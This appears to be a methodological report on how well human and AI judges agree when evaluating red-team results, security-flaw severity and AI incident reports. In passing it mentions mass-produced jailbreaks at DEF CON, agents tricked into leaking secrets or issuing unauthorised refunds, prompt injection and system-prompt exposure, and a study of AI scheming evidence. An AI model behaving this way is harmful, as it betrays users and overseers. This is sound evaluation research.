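Red-teamers often use success rates to compare models, so a judge that is too strict or too lenient might do little damage if it erred equally on every model. Wan and colleagues found two judges that did not. Human labels showed Llama-2 and Llama-3 to be about equally weak, with 22 successes against Llama-2 and 26 against Llama-3, a gap that chance could easily produce. Six of the judges put the two models' success rates within one percentage point of each other.

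With the HarmBench classifier as judge, Llama-2 appeared more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3. OpenAI's Moderation tool reversed the order, with Llama-3 appearing more than twice as vulnerable. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the second gap was statistically significant. Still, papers that each used only one of these judges could have reached opposite conclusions about which model was more robust.

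The two gaps have different causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama-3, and 14 of those answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The Moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the annotator had not counted as successes, and 32 of those contained stock refusal phrases.

Large differences were much more consistent across judges. Every judge rated one attack method more successful than the other, by 58 to 91 points. When a published comparison shows a gap that wide, readers can probably trust it whichever judge the researchers used. When models differ by only two or three points, researchers should use a second judge before anyone draws a conclusion.

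The main weakness of the experiment is that only the first author labelled the data. Wan and colleagues wrote the labelling rule after a pilot and fixed it before the real labelling began, which is good practice, and they call the labels one explicit reference, not the truth. But the kappas in the table measure agreement with one person. Ganguli's reviewers reached only 0.55 with each other on a looser question. A second human might well have agreed with the first author less than the best judge did, and without a second set of labels we can't tell whether 0.81 is impressive. With only 48 successes, changing a handful of labels would also change the kappas in every row.

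The experiment also used old models. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and GPT-4o is far less capable than the best judges available in late 2026. Newer judges would probably make fewer outright mistakes, but they might still disagree about whether an absurd fake news story counts as harm.

### A scanner with a replaceable judge

Companies that test their own AI systems often use a scanner, a program that sends thousands of hostile prompts and reports a success rate for each category of attack. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, a popular open-source scanner. Most of Garak's built-in judges are simple rules that search for particular words or patterns. The researchers ran 25 attack categories against three models, collected about 23,000 answers, and had a language model, Grok-4.1, judge them as well.

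The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Erez and colleagues describe the consistency in those six as near-random, but in the worst category the rule and the language model disagreed 97% of the time. That is too often to be random, and it suggests that the rule was detecting something other than success.

A third AI model, GPT-5.2, served as a referee to determine which was right. In the 22 unstable categories, Grok-4.1 matched the referee on 89% of answers and Garak's judges on 72%. Garak's judges did better in four categories, perhaps because success there means producing specific text, which a pattern search can detect reliably and with little computation.

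How far to trust the 89% depends on the referee. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, and the referee agreed on 93% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. That agreement is respectable, but the sample averaged only eight answers per category, and again only one person labelled it. The referee also raised false alarms more often than it missed problems, by ten to four. Because the referee and Grok-4.1 are both language models, they may agree partly because they misread the same answers, which could make Grok-4.1 look more accurate than it is. The finding that the scanner's results change with its judge is more secure than the 89% because it doesn't depend on the referee.

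### Why the verdicts differ

Two judges can disagree because they define harm differently, because one of them made a mistake, because of the cutoff on a scale, or because evidence about what the system did is missing. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to know which one applies.

Wan and colleagues give an example of a disagreement over definitions. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 produced an obviously absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and the Moderation tool flagged it as violent, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. More facts about the story would not settle the disagreement, because the full text was already available to every judge.

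The underlying choice is whether to judge if the model did what the user wanted or if the output could hurt anyone. The human annotator's rule mixed the two. For requests about weapons or hacking, an answer counted as a success if the model agreed and offered steps, even if they wouldn't fully work. For fake news or insults, the content had to be capable of causing harm. When a model agreed to explain bomb-making but gave a recipe for sauce, the annotator recorded a failure because the model hadn't done the task. Another sensible annotator could have been concerned that the model agreed to the request at all.

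Other disagreements are plain errors. The Moderation tool is given the answer without the request and is triggered by individual words, so it flags a refusal that mentions bombs, which no reasonable definition would count as a successful attack. For this one judge, the 80 disagreements with the annotator can be roughly sorted into errors and differences of definition. Thirty-two were the apparent refusals it flagged for Llama-3. Another 23 were missed answers to misinformation requests, which reflect the tool's definition because it has no category for misinformation. The remaining 25 are harder to assign.

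Errors were more one-sided in a study of bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek and a smaller trained classifier using a collection of 9,942 reports from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. The models usually recognised valid reports but often accepted invalid ones too.

When a judge gives numeric scores, the cutoff for success can change both the success rate and the judge's agreement with human labels. Wan and colleagues used one prompt that had GPT-4o score harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a success rate of 4.6% and a kappa of 0.65 with the human labels. Counting only the maximum score, as some published papers do, lowered the rate to 1.3% and kappa to 0.31 on the same set of scores. Results from a different prompt, with scores from 0 to 10, barely changed with the cutoff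 because nearly all the scores were at one end of the scale or the other.

A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to tell success from failure. The annotator could judge whether a piece of code would work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country's history was false, and might have accepted an invented claim as plausible. More expertise would help with such claims, but it is not enough when the system under test is an agent that can send emails or move money, because the agent's written answer may not describe what happened.

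### Checking what the system did

An agent can report that it leaked a confidential file when it didn't, or refuse in the chat but leave the file where an outsider can read it. A judge who reads only the final message will get both cases wrong.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test bed that checks the records instead. It contains ten real agent applications, including a trading assistant, a banking assistant and an email tool, and 46 scenarios. Each scenario states in advance a rule the agent must keep and a specific violation the attacker is trying to cause. For a leak, a separate program then searches the relevant messages or files for the protected information. For an unauthorised refund, it looks for payments newly marked as refunded. The program compares the application with its state at the start of the test, so it doesn't attribute old records to the agent.

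The attacking tool's own rating of its success goes in a separate column. In the two case studies that Zhou and colleagues describe, the outcome was clear from the records. In one, none of the agent's ten replies contained the secret it was protecting. In the other, all three protected facts had reached someone who should not have had them.

This method also distinguishes a failed attack from an invalid test. If the hostile input didn't reach the agent, or the run timed out, the absence of a leak is not evidence that the agent resisted. A reviewer who records such a run as "attack failed" makes the system look safer than the test justifies. Zhou and colleagues point out that even a completed run with no violation shows only that this attack did not work under these conditions.

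Reviewers can determine from records whether an event occurred, provided that someone specified the event beforehand. The search for a leak checks for known values in a known place, so an agent that paraphrased the secret, or put it somewhere the program doesn't inspect, could pass. Reviewers also can't determine from records whether the rule was the right one or whether the user had implicitly permitted the action. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its three break-ins and still changed its account of why they happened. For a fake news story or dangerous advice, the text is the whole output, so reviewers have no further record to consult.

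### Adjudication at DEF CON

The 2024 DEF CON exercise is the best-documented case of people triaging red-team findings in bulk. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 reports about one language model, OLMo. A panel of researchers, mostly from the model's developer and a partner institute, decided which reports showed a real flaw and paid out $7,400. The paper gives no agreement statistic, and the panel's procedure would not have produced one because its members discussed reports with each other and with the submitters. The paper does show where a reviewer's verdict can depend on something other than the finding.

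The panel asked whether a flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. To save time, the panel began with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. It returned most reports to their authors at this first stage. The most common reason was that the report showed a single bad answer of a known kind, but the panel wanted proof of a systematic failure.

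The panel changed that standard during the event. On the first day it added a $50 prize for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic ones. Participants found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and claim $50 for each. At the end of that day the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks. The same report could therefore earn money on the first day and nothing on the second. To anyone who later compared the verdicts, this rule change would look like disagreement between reviewers.

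Documentation problems also affected the panel's decisions. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The model card said the model supported all common uses, so this looked like a flaw, and the panel amended the card. But another document, which participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice, and a reviewer who had read it could have dismissed the finding. Partway through the reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had connected the model's safety filter in a more permissive way than expected. Some attacks may have succeeded more because of this than because of weaknesses in the filter.

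Other judgments needed outside knowledge. Panel members had to determine whether a chemical formula was dangerous, and they consulted legal experts on legal questions. Whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, which the panel could not learn from a transcript, or on whose law and customs applied. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel coped partly because hackers tend to make similar submissions. A company whose users are the general public would receive a wider range.

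The software recorded every prompt and output, which worked well as a safeguard because participants couldn't leave out their failed attempts. Spot checks of those records found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

### Repeated severity scores for software flaws

Agreement on severity is much less well documented for AI. Ganguli and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to rate how harmful the answers were and how easily someone could act on them, but they saw no clear signal in the ratings and left them out of the paper. The closest substitute for this evidence comes from software security, which has a standard severity scale and a long-running debate about it.

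The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. The person scoring it answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs to be on the same network, whether a user has to do something for the attack to work, and how much confidential data is at risk. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score, which is rated low up to 3.9, medium up to 6.9, high up to 8.9 and critical from 9. Two people can get different scores only if they answer at least one question differently.

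Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and had them score common types of flaw. They disagreed on basic matters such as whether an attack counts as coming over the network and whether it requires action by a user. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% changed a severity rating they had given earlier. The plan was for each person to score four flaws. If the 68% changed at least one of four ratings, and the changes were independent, roughly a quarter of all the repeated ratings moved to a different severity band.

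The problems had more to do with particular questions in CVSS than with how long participants had worked in security or how well they knew the official guidance, which 30% had never read. About 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful, which is reasonable if they only need a rough order of priority.

*Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of AI models that score bug bounty reports, describes a real case in which reading one question differently moves the score by up to 1.4 points, which can be enough to change the severity band. In another case, the human label and some of the models' answers rested on different assumptions about who calls the faulty code. Neither involved a reasoning error, because the report didn't include that information.

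Language models can also fail to follow the formula. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a model without special training gave a severity label that matched its own numeric score only 37.0% of the time. When the researchers ignored the label and calculated the severity from the model's eight answers, accuracy on a sample of 2,000 flaws rose from 20.8% to 43.5%. Training on past cases raised accuracy to 69.6%. Since a simple method based on word counts reached 65.3%, much of what the trained model learned may have been which words go with which ratings.

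Another trained classifier did better on flaws that had no official score yet. According to *VLAI* (2025), its ratings matched the later official ones about 85% of the time, and most of the rest were off by one severity band. But an official rating is one organisation's answers to eight questions. Given how often Wunder's participants reversed themselves, a model that matched official ratings perfectly would have to reproduce some arbitrary choices.

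### Outside experts and Claude's severity ratings

The largest recent comparison comes from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws. The findings concern ordinary software rather than the behaviour of an AI system, but the triage is similar. Claude proposes a severity rating, and a human expert at an outside firm checks whether the flaw is real and rates its severity again.

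The first results came from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reported in April that the experts gave the same rating as Claude to 89% of 198 findings and came within one level on 98%. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) showed almost the same agreement in November, on a sample more than nine times as large. The table shows the dashboard's counts, with Claude's ratings in the rows.

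| | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude: critical** | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| **Claude: high** | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| **Claude: medium** | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| **Claude: low** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88.0% of the 1,868 findings, with a kappa of about 0.78. Most of that agreement comes from the 1,079 findings that both rated high. Agreement was weaker on critical ratings. The firms kept only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56%, and changed 14 of them to low. The firms rated 189 findings critical, and Claude had given 170 of those the same rating. Claude therefore rarely under-rated a critical flaw in this sample, but a team that acted only on its critical ratings would have treated many lesser problems as emergencies.

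Other figures from the same programme show much lower agreement, so the sample needs a closer look. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) covered 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical and that experts had since reviewed. The experts confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Of the 1,587 confirmed flaws, 1,094 (69%) kept a high or critical rating, compared with 96% in the November table.

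Improvement in Claude cannot be the main explanation, though it may have contributed. By May, experts had found 493 real flaws that did not deserve Claude's high or critical rating, but the November table, which should be cumulative, has only 57 such cases. Most of the downgraded findings must be missing from it. The table covers findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists what the company has reported to software maintainers or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to high and critical flaws. A downgraded finding is presumably less likely to reach the ledger, and so less likely to count as a disagreement. Because the 88% applies to flaws that survived triage, May's 62.4% is the better guide to how often experts accept Claude's high ratings.

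It is also unclear how independent the second rating was. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies that Claude's severity rating is recorded before any outside review, but it does not specify that the firms rate findings without seeing that rating. An expert who sees "high" at the top of a report may leave the rating unchanged unless it is obviously wrong. People who score software flaws change their own ratings so often that 88% exact agreement between two assessors working separately would be remarkable.

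When the ratings differed, the firm's was lower in 169 of 225 cases. Anthropic says this is because the firms take account of each project's own severity rules, which Claude cannot see when it makes its rating. If so, the gap would shrink if Claude had the rules, but Claude might simply exaggerate. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, objects that the ledger omits the CVSS answers behind each rating and may mix ratings made by different methods. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but the objection is sound. Without the eight answers from both sides, outside readers can't tell whether Claude and the firms disagreed about how an attacker gets in or about how much damage would follow, or which of them had the better reason.

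## How well reviewers agree on AI incident reports

Reviewers of AI incident reports usually work from another person's account, often a news story, and can't rerun the system or open its logs. Only a few studies have measured how well people agree on these reports, and most are small. Their results range from a weighted kappa of 0.31 to a perfect 1.00, depending largely on what the reviewers had to decide.

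### The MIT pilot

In June 2026, MIT published a pilot study that tested whether language models can classify reports for its AI Incident Tracker as consistently as experts.

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents. The sample had one incident from each of the tracker's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. The reviewers followed the same instructions as the models and used no outside knowledge. For each incident, they rated the severity of ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms. They also chose a risk level under the EU AI Act (from minimal to unacceptable), a domain (such as discrimination or malicious use) and one of 24 subdomains. For the cause, they labeled whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether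 it arose before or after deployment.

Weighted kappa between the two reviewers was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, but the ten ratings of each incident are not independent. MIT suggests that the reviewers disagreed because they had different experience, the reports were incomplete, and the categories call for judgment.

The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each rating. Eight AI models classified the same ten incidents, and MIT compared their answers with the consensus. On severity, several models scored above the reviewers' agreement of 0.31. Two of the three with the clearest leads, Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 27B, were small, cheap models. Every model scored above the reviewers' agreement on cause. Most roughly matched the reviewers' agreement on domain, and those that fell short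 on subdomain did so by about one incident. The EU risk level was much harder, with four of the eight models having a negative kappa.

MIT then tried to improve the instructions. It asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read all the models' explanations for their EU risk levels, especially where those levels differed from the consensus, and to propose clarifications. The team tested five clarifications separately and then together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five classifications.

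The team also ran each model three times on each incident. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku had been one of the best models on severity, so a good score on ten incidents can mean little.

### What it means to match the experts

MIT's pilot measured how often two experts agreed, not how accurate they were, and they did not agree much on severity. MIT concludes that automated classification has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline", but a model that matches the experts could be making as many mistakes as they do.

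The comparison also favours the models. Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, make independent mistakes, and always reach the right answer after discussion. Before discussion, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of cases. A model that is right 70% of the time will match their consensus on 70% of cases, so it will beat the 68% human baseline despite being less accurate than either reviewer.

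A fairer test treats the model as one more reviewer and compares its labels with each person's original labels. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of a program that picks out the incidents relevant to a particular question. Three people labelled incidents for a question about injuries and damage involving autonomous vehicles, and four for a question about chatbots and self-harm. Average kappa between two people was 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. Average kappa between the model and a person was higher, at 0.69 and 0.81, even though the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was small and already old.

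That is better evidence that a model can do as well as a human rater, but it comes from very few raters. In one of the four chatbot comparisons the model and the person agreed perfectly, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect the person may have seen the model's labels. Without that comparison, the chatbot average would fall from 0.81 to about 0.75, which is still above the human figure.

A human baseline can be too high as well as too low. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to identify which work tasks an AI system had been doing in each of 286 incidents. Two researchers then separately recorded whether they agreed with the model's answers, and the study used their agreement with each other as its baseline. People who have read the same suggested answer are likely to agree more than people who start from a blank form. The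 model's kappa with the researchers' consensus was 0.76, below this baseline, so the researchers tightened the instructions before using the model on the full set.

### Tuning on the same ten incidents

MIT tested its clearer instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to develop them, which inflates the result. Opus 4.6 wrote the clarifications after reading where models had gone wrong on those incidents, so a clarification can fix one of those cases without helping on new ones.

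Trying several versions of the instructions and keeping the best adds to the problem. A model that would match the experts on 60% of all incidents has a 17% chance of matching them on eight or more in a random sample of ten. If a team tried six equally good versions with such a model, and the results were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one version scored eight or more. Real versions share most of their text, so the true effect would be smaller.

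Clearer instructions probably helped. Half the models had scored below chance on the EU risk level, which suggests the original wording was confusing. But only testing on new incidents can show how much of the improvement is real, and MIT plans to reserve a set of human-reviewed incidents for this purpose.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) already analyses 44,940 severity ratings from the tracker, 30 for each incident. But Mylius, who built the original tool, advised readers in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) to treat any trends as illustrative. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and that ratings varied more when they depended on wording than when there was something to count.

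### Three studies with higher agreement

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, designed a form for reporting AI security incidents, in which somebody attacks an AI system. Three of them used it to tag five incidents. Their agreement, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and averaged 0.71. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was about 0.55. Two coders who use ten tags each would share about eight at 0.71 and about seven at 0.55. This gap led the team to recommend language models only as an aid to human coders.

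The three reviewers disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. They also had trouble judging whether an incident could happen to other AI systems. Outsiders would probably agree less, because these reviewers had helped design the form and the team had already revised it after a trial on 16 incidents.

Microsoft engineers were much more consistent on a narrower question. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 serious failures, mostly outages and errors, in a service that runs AI models for customers. Engineers attributed each failure to the infrastructure, the model's configuration, the engine that runs the model, or operations. When the team labelled 31 of the failures a second time to check consistency, kappa was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00).

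The paper puts raw agreement at about 90%, which is slightly too low for a kappa of 0.89. About 60% of the failures came from the engine and 20% from the infrastructure, so chance agreement in a typical sample would be a little over 40%. Raw agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of about 0.83, which is also high. A kappa of 0.89 would require about 29 matches out of 31, or 94%.

These engineers had system logs and written post-mortems, and they did not have to judge harm. They also had a rule for failures with several causes: choose the one that appears first in the incident summary. Two people who follow that rule should agree nearly every time, but the cause they record depends on how a colleague happened to order the summary.

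In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 AI failures into six classes. An engineer at Meta labelled 20 of them without seeing Bajaj's labels, and all 20 matched, for a kappa of 1.00. Bajaj discloses that the engineer had written a closely related paper, which *Evaluation Blindness* cites. There is no sign that the labels leaked, but someone who has published research on how AI systems fail may be more likely than a newcomer to think in the same categories as Bajaj.

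The descriptions may have made the task easy. A simple keyword-matching program reproduced 49 of Bajaj's 50 labels, although Bajaj had developed the keywords on the same cases. Also, 20 matches out of 20 are consistent with a true agreement rate as low as about 83%.

### Kinds of harm, causes and intentions

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI incidents, found slightly better agreement on harms than on causes, whereas the Microsoft result suggests the opposite. The study collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and measured agreement on a random 150 before the coders discussed them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it.

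The likely reason is what each question covered. The coders had to name the kind of harm, such as psychological or physical, without rating how bad it was. Their list of failures included misuse and weak governance as well as technical faults. Agreement was lowest where they had to separate improper use from malicious use, or a breach of social norms from a breach of the rules. News stories often don't include what a user intended, so coders have to guess. They also flagged cases in which a serious harm was plausible but the report did not confirm it, and kappa for that flag was only 0.58. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional for this reason.

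One of their cases shows how much a coding rule can affect the result. A weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The team coded the harm as a loss of rights because the student was not physically injured. It coded the failure as unreliable technology, although the lack of a human check before the police response also contributed. Another coder could defend a different category for either the harm or the failure.

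In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, meaning that an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers don't want. Two experts rated the strength of the evidence in 52 posts, giving each a score out of nine. Their weighted kappa was 0.70, which is surprisingly good for a question about an AI system's intent. However, the team chose posts showing each behaviour as well as posts with no evidence of scheming, which gives a wide range of scores and tends to raise kappa.

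Of nine models that scored the same posts, Opus 4.6 agreed best with the experts' consensus, at 0.77, and the team used it alone to score the full collection. Agreement between repeated runs of the same model ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 across models. The final count was 698 incidents with a score of five or more. Of these, 516 scored exactly five, so a model one point stricter would have removed 74% of them. Weighted kappa hardly penalises a one-point difference, even though one point can determine whether a post counts as an incident.

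The table sets out the agreement between people in these studies. The statistics differ, so the order is only rough.

| Study | What people judged | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Severity of harm | 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| MIT | EU AI Act risk level | 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Relevance to a set question | Two topics | Kappa 0.56 and 0.68 |
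| Jiao and colleagues | Plausible but unconfirmed harm | 150 incidents | Kappa 0.58 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of failure, including misuse | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.67 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Evidence of scheming | 52 posts | Weighted kappa 0.70 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Open tags on a security form | 5 incidents | Jaccard 0.71 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.73 |
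| Ranganathan and colleagues | Technical cause of a service failure | 31 failures | Kappa 0.89 |
| Bajaj | Class of failure | 20 incidents | Kappa 1.00 |

People seem to agree most when the answer is a fact stated in the report and the categories don't overlap. Narrow technical causes often meet both conditions, while severity and intent seldom do. Mengesha's detailed results fit this account. People agreed well on whether the harmful event had happened, with a kappa of 0.80 for vehicles and 0.87 for chatbots. They agreed less on whether the case involved the right kind of vehicle (0.67), which depended on how automated the car was, or the right kind of conversation (0.51), which depended partly on whether the user was in the United States. A short news summary may leave out both the level of automation and the user's location.

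Technical labels can also be hard to apply. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents, mostly software security reports, into 20 categories. A person then checked samples, recording a judgment before seeing the models' answers. The models were right 93% of the time when they chose "prompt injection", in which hostile text takes control of an AI system. When they chose weaknesses in the databases that AI systems search by meaning, they were right 13% of the time, because they confused these with poisoned data.

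Another weak category, at 31%, was the exposure of a system's hidden instructions. Attackers often expose those instructions to write a better prompt injection, so many incidents belong in both categories, but each could have only one label. The method reproduced just 26% of the labels on a separate set of 46 incidents that another group had collected and labelled.

### Ambiguities in the events themselves

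Better categories would not remove every disagreement, because some events have no obvious boundaries. Paeth and colleagues, who edit AIID or work with its data, describe several ways an event's boundaries can be unclear.

An editor can record the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as one incident or thousands, and its dates are unclear too. It is unclear when the faulty algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long afterwards for families whose children went into foster care. Disinformation campaigns can also be recorded as one incident or many. AIID has a separate entry for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, but other entries each cover a whole Russian campaign. Investigators sometimes group car crashes together without giving enough detail for an editor to separate them.

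Automated collection can also count the same event more than once. The OECD monitor groups articles about the same event within a four-day window, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, so a follow-up article a week later may be counted as a new incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count repeated failures and how to distinguish an incident from a near miss as unresolved problems. Two reviewers with different instructions can therefore produce different totals even if both follow them correctly.

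The number of people harmed can be even less certain. Mengesha's program searched AIID for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Some entries were about a single person, while others combined many cases in one story. A reviewer who rates severity by the number of victims could choose almost any level.

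Some incidents have no identifiable victim. One AIID entry concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues regard this as a possible harm to society, even if no viewer could show an injury. A reviewer who expects an injured person would dismiss the report.

Whether an AI system caused an incident is often uncertain because it depends on what would have happened without the system. Developers have better information than outside editors, but they may not have kept the relevant logs, or a customer may have changed the system. Paeth and colleagues point out that some of this information is permanently lost, and that mandatory reporting would not recover it.

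These uncertainties can have legal consequences. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act gives companies 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The Act's definition covers only harm that has happened, not near misses. Reviewers who disagree about what happened may therefore disagree about which deadline applies, or whether any deadline applies.

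Reviewers can reach agreement by assuming the worst when a report doesn't establish whether anyone was harmed. The two coders for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) did this. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered significant harm. A shared assumption like this removes one reason to disagree, but it also adds unconfirmed harm to the data.

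The Goals, Methods, and Failures classification scheme, used on AIID, handles uncertainty better by having annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and record the passage and reasoning behind it. Two annotators may still choose different labels, but a reader can see whether they disagree about a fact or a guess.

Clearer definitions have also helped elsewhere on AIID. CSET repeatedly revised its scheme for classifying harm, adding new definitions and examples. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people with different cultural and personal experience differ on what counts as harm.

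### Agreement in patient safety

Patient-safety researchers have coded incidents for much longer than AI researchers, and their agreement also varies by question. Gaal, Verstappen and colleagues (2011) reviewed the records of 1,000 Dutch patients in *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*. Three reviewers independently read the same 50 records. Kappa was 0.58 for whether a preventable incident had occurred, 0.64 for its type, 0.63 for the severity of harm and 0.74 for the first underlying cause. When GPs in the English prison study judged whether avoidable harm had occurred, kappa was only 0.12.

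Agreement on severity was about twice as high in the Dutch study as in the MIT pilot. The levels of the Dutch scale described what had happened to the patient, such as extra monitoring, temporary harm or admission to hospital, which reviewers could look up in the medical record. MIT's reviewers had to use published reports to rate harms such as damage to civil rights. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different scales and statistics, but it suggests that people can agree reasonably well on severity when each level describes something they can check.

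*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) used fuller material, 300 Australian investigation reports averaging more than 21 pages each. Two researchers classified 20 reports together for practice and then 40 independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.95 on the main type of incident, such as a fall or a medication problem, and 0.82 on the more detailed classification of what had gone wrong.

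The study's main finding is that investigators focused too much on individual staff and patients and too little on the wider health system. This finding depends on a harder question, which is what factors contributed to each incident. A single researcher coded each report for these factors and took unclear cases to a weekly meeting. The meetings probably made the coding more consistent, but the paper reports no kappa for it, so the strongest agreement figures are for the easiest questions.

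## Settling disagreements and revising the criteria

Ruth wants to escalate the gas report and Imran wants to file a bug. Their company needs a procedure, called adjudication, to turn their two labels into one decision. The company can also use the disagreement to find out what in its written rules let two careful people reach different answers.

### From two labels to one decision

The simplest procedure is for the reviewers to talk until they agree, as MIT's two experts did in the incident-tracker pilot. This takes up both reviewers' time and hides the original dispute. MIT's consensus ratings alone don't show how often the two experts disagreed about severity. A consensus label also doesn't show whether the reviewers accepted the better argument or deferred to the more senior person. Discussion suits a pilot, where the reasons for a disagreement are often more useful than the final label,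 provided the team saves the original labels first.

A third reviewer can decide instead. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind did this in a red-teaming exercise in January 2024. The 225 participants tried to make a chatbot break its content rules, which produced 8,360 conversations. Two annotators read each conversation, rated it on a four-step scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then added a rating and an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings.

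Arbitrators usually accepted something in each annotator's argument and then wrote their own view. The written reasoning makes their decisions easier to check later, but an arbitrator who has read two arguments is no longer an independent reviewer. The process is also time-consuming. Annotation took 1,622 hours, or about 12 minutes per conversation, which was slightly longer than the red-teaming itself.

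STAR's two-step threshold saves some of that work but misses an important kind of conflict. If one annotator chooses "probably broke the rule" and the other "probably didn't", their answers are opposite but only one step apart, so no arbitrator sees the case. A triage team would do better to have a third reviewer look at every conflict that changes what happens to the report.

When reviewers are deciding whether to flag a report, a majority vote needs a third reviewer only if the first two disagree. Reviewers A and B disagreed on 60 of 1,000 reports, so a third reviewer would need to review only those 60. The third reviewer has to work without seeing the earlier labels, or the vote isn't independent. Readers can't tell how close the vote was unless the team publishes the split.

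Majority voting works badly for the cases most reviewers miss. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of recognising a type of serious report, and their mistakes are independent. At least two of them will recognise it only 35% of the time, so the vote is slightly worse than a single reviewer. Majority voting suits routine cases that most reviewers get right.

When delay is dangerous, a team can act on the higher severity rating until someone has checked it. A and B would then escalate 80 reports between them, instead of the 50 each would have escalated alone. Public health has a stronger version of this rule. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. The researchers would escalate an AI incident before anyone has confirmed harm if there is little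 time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and its effects.

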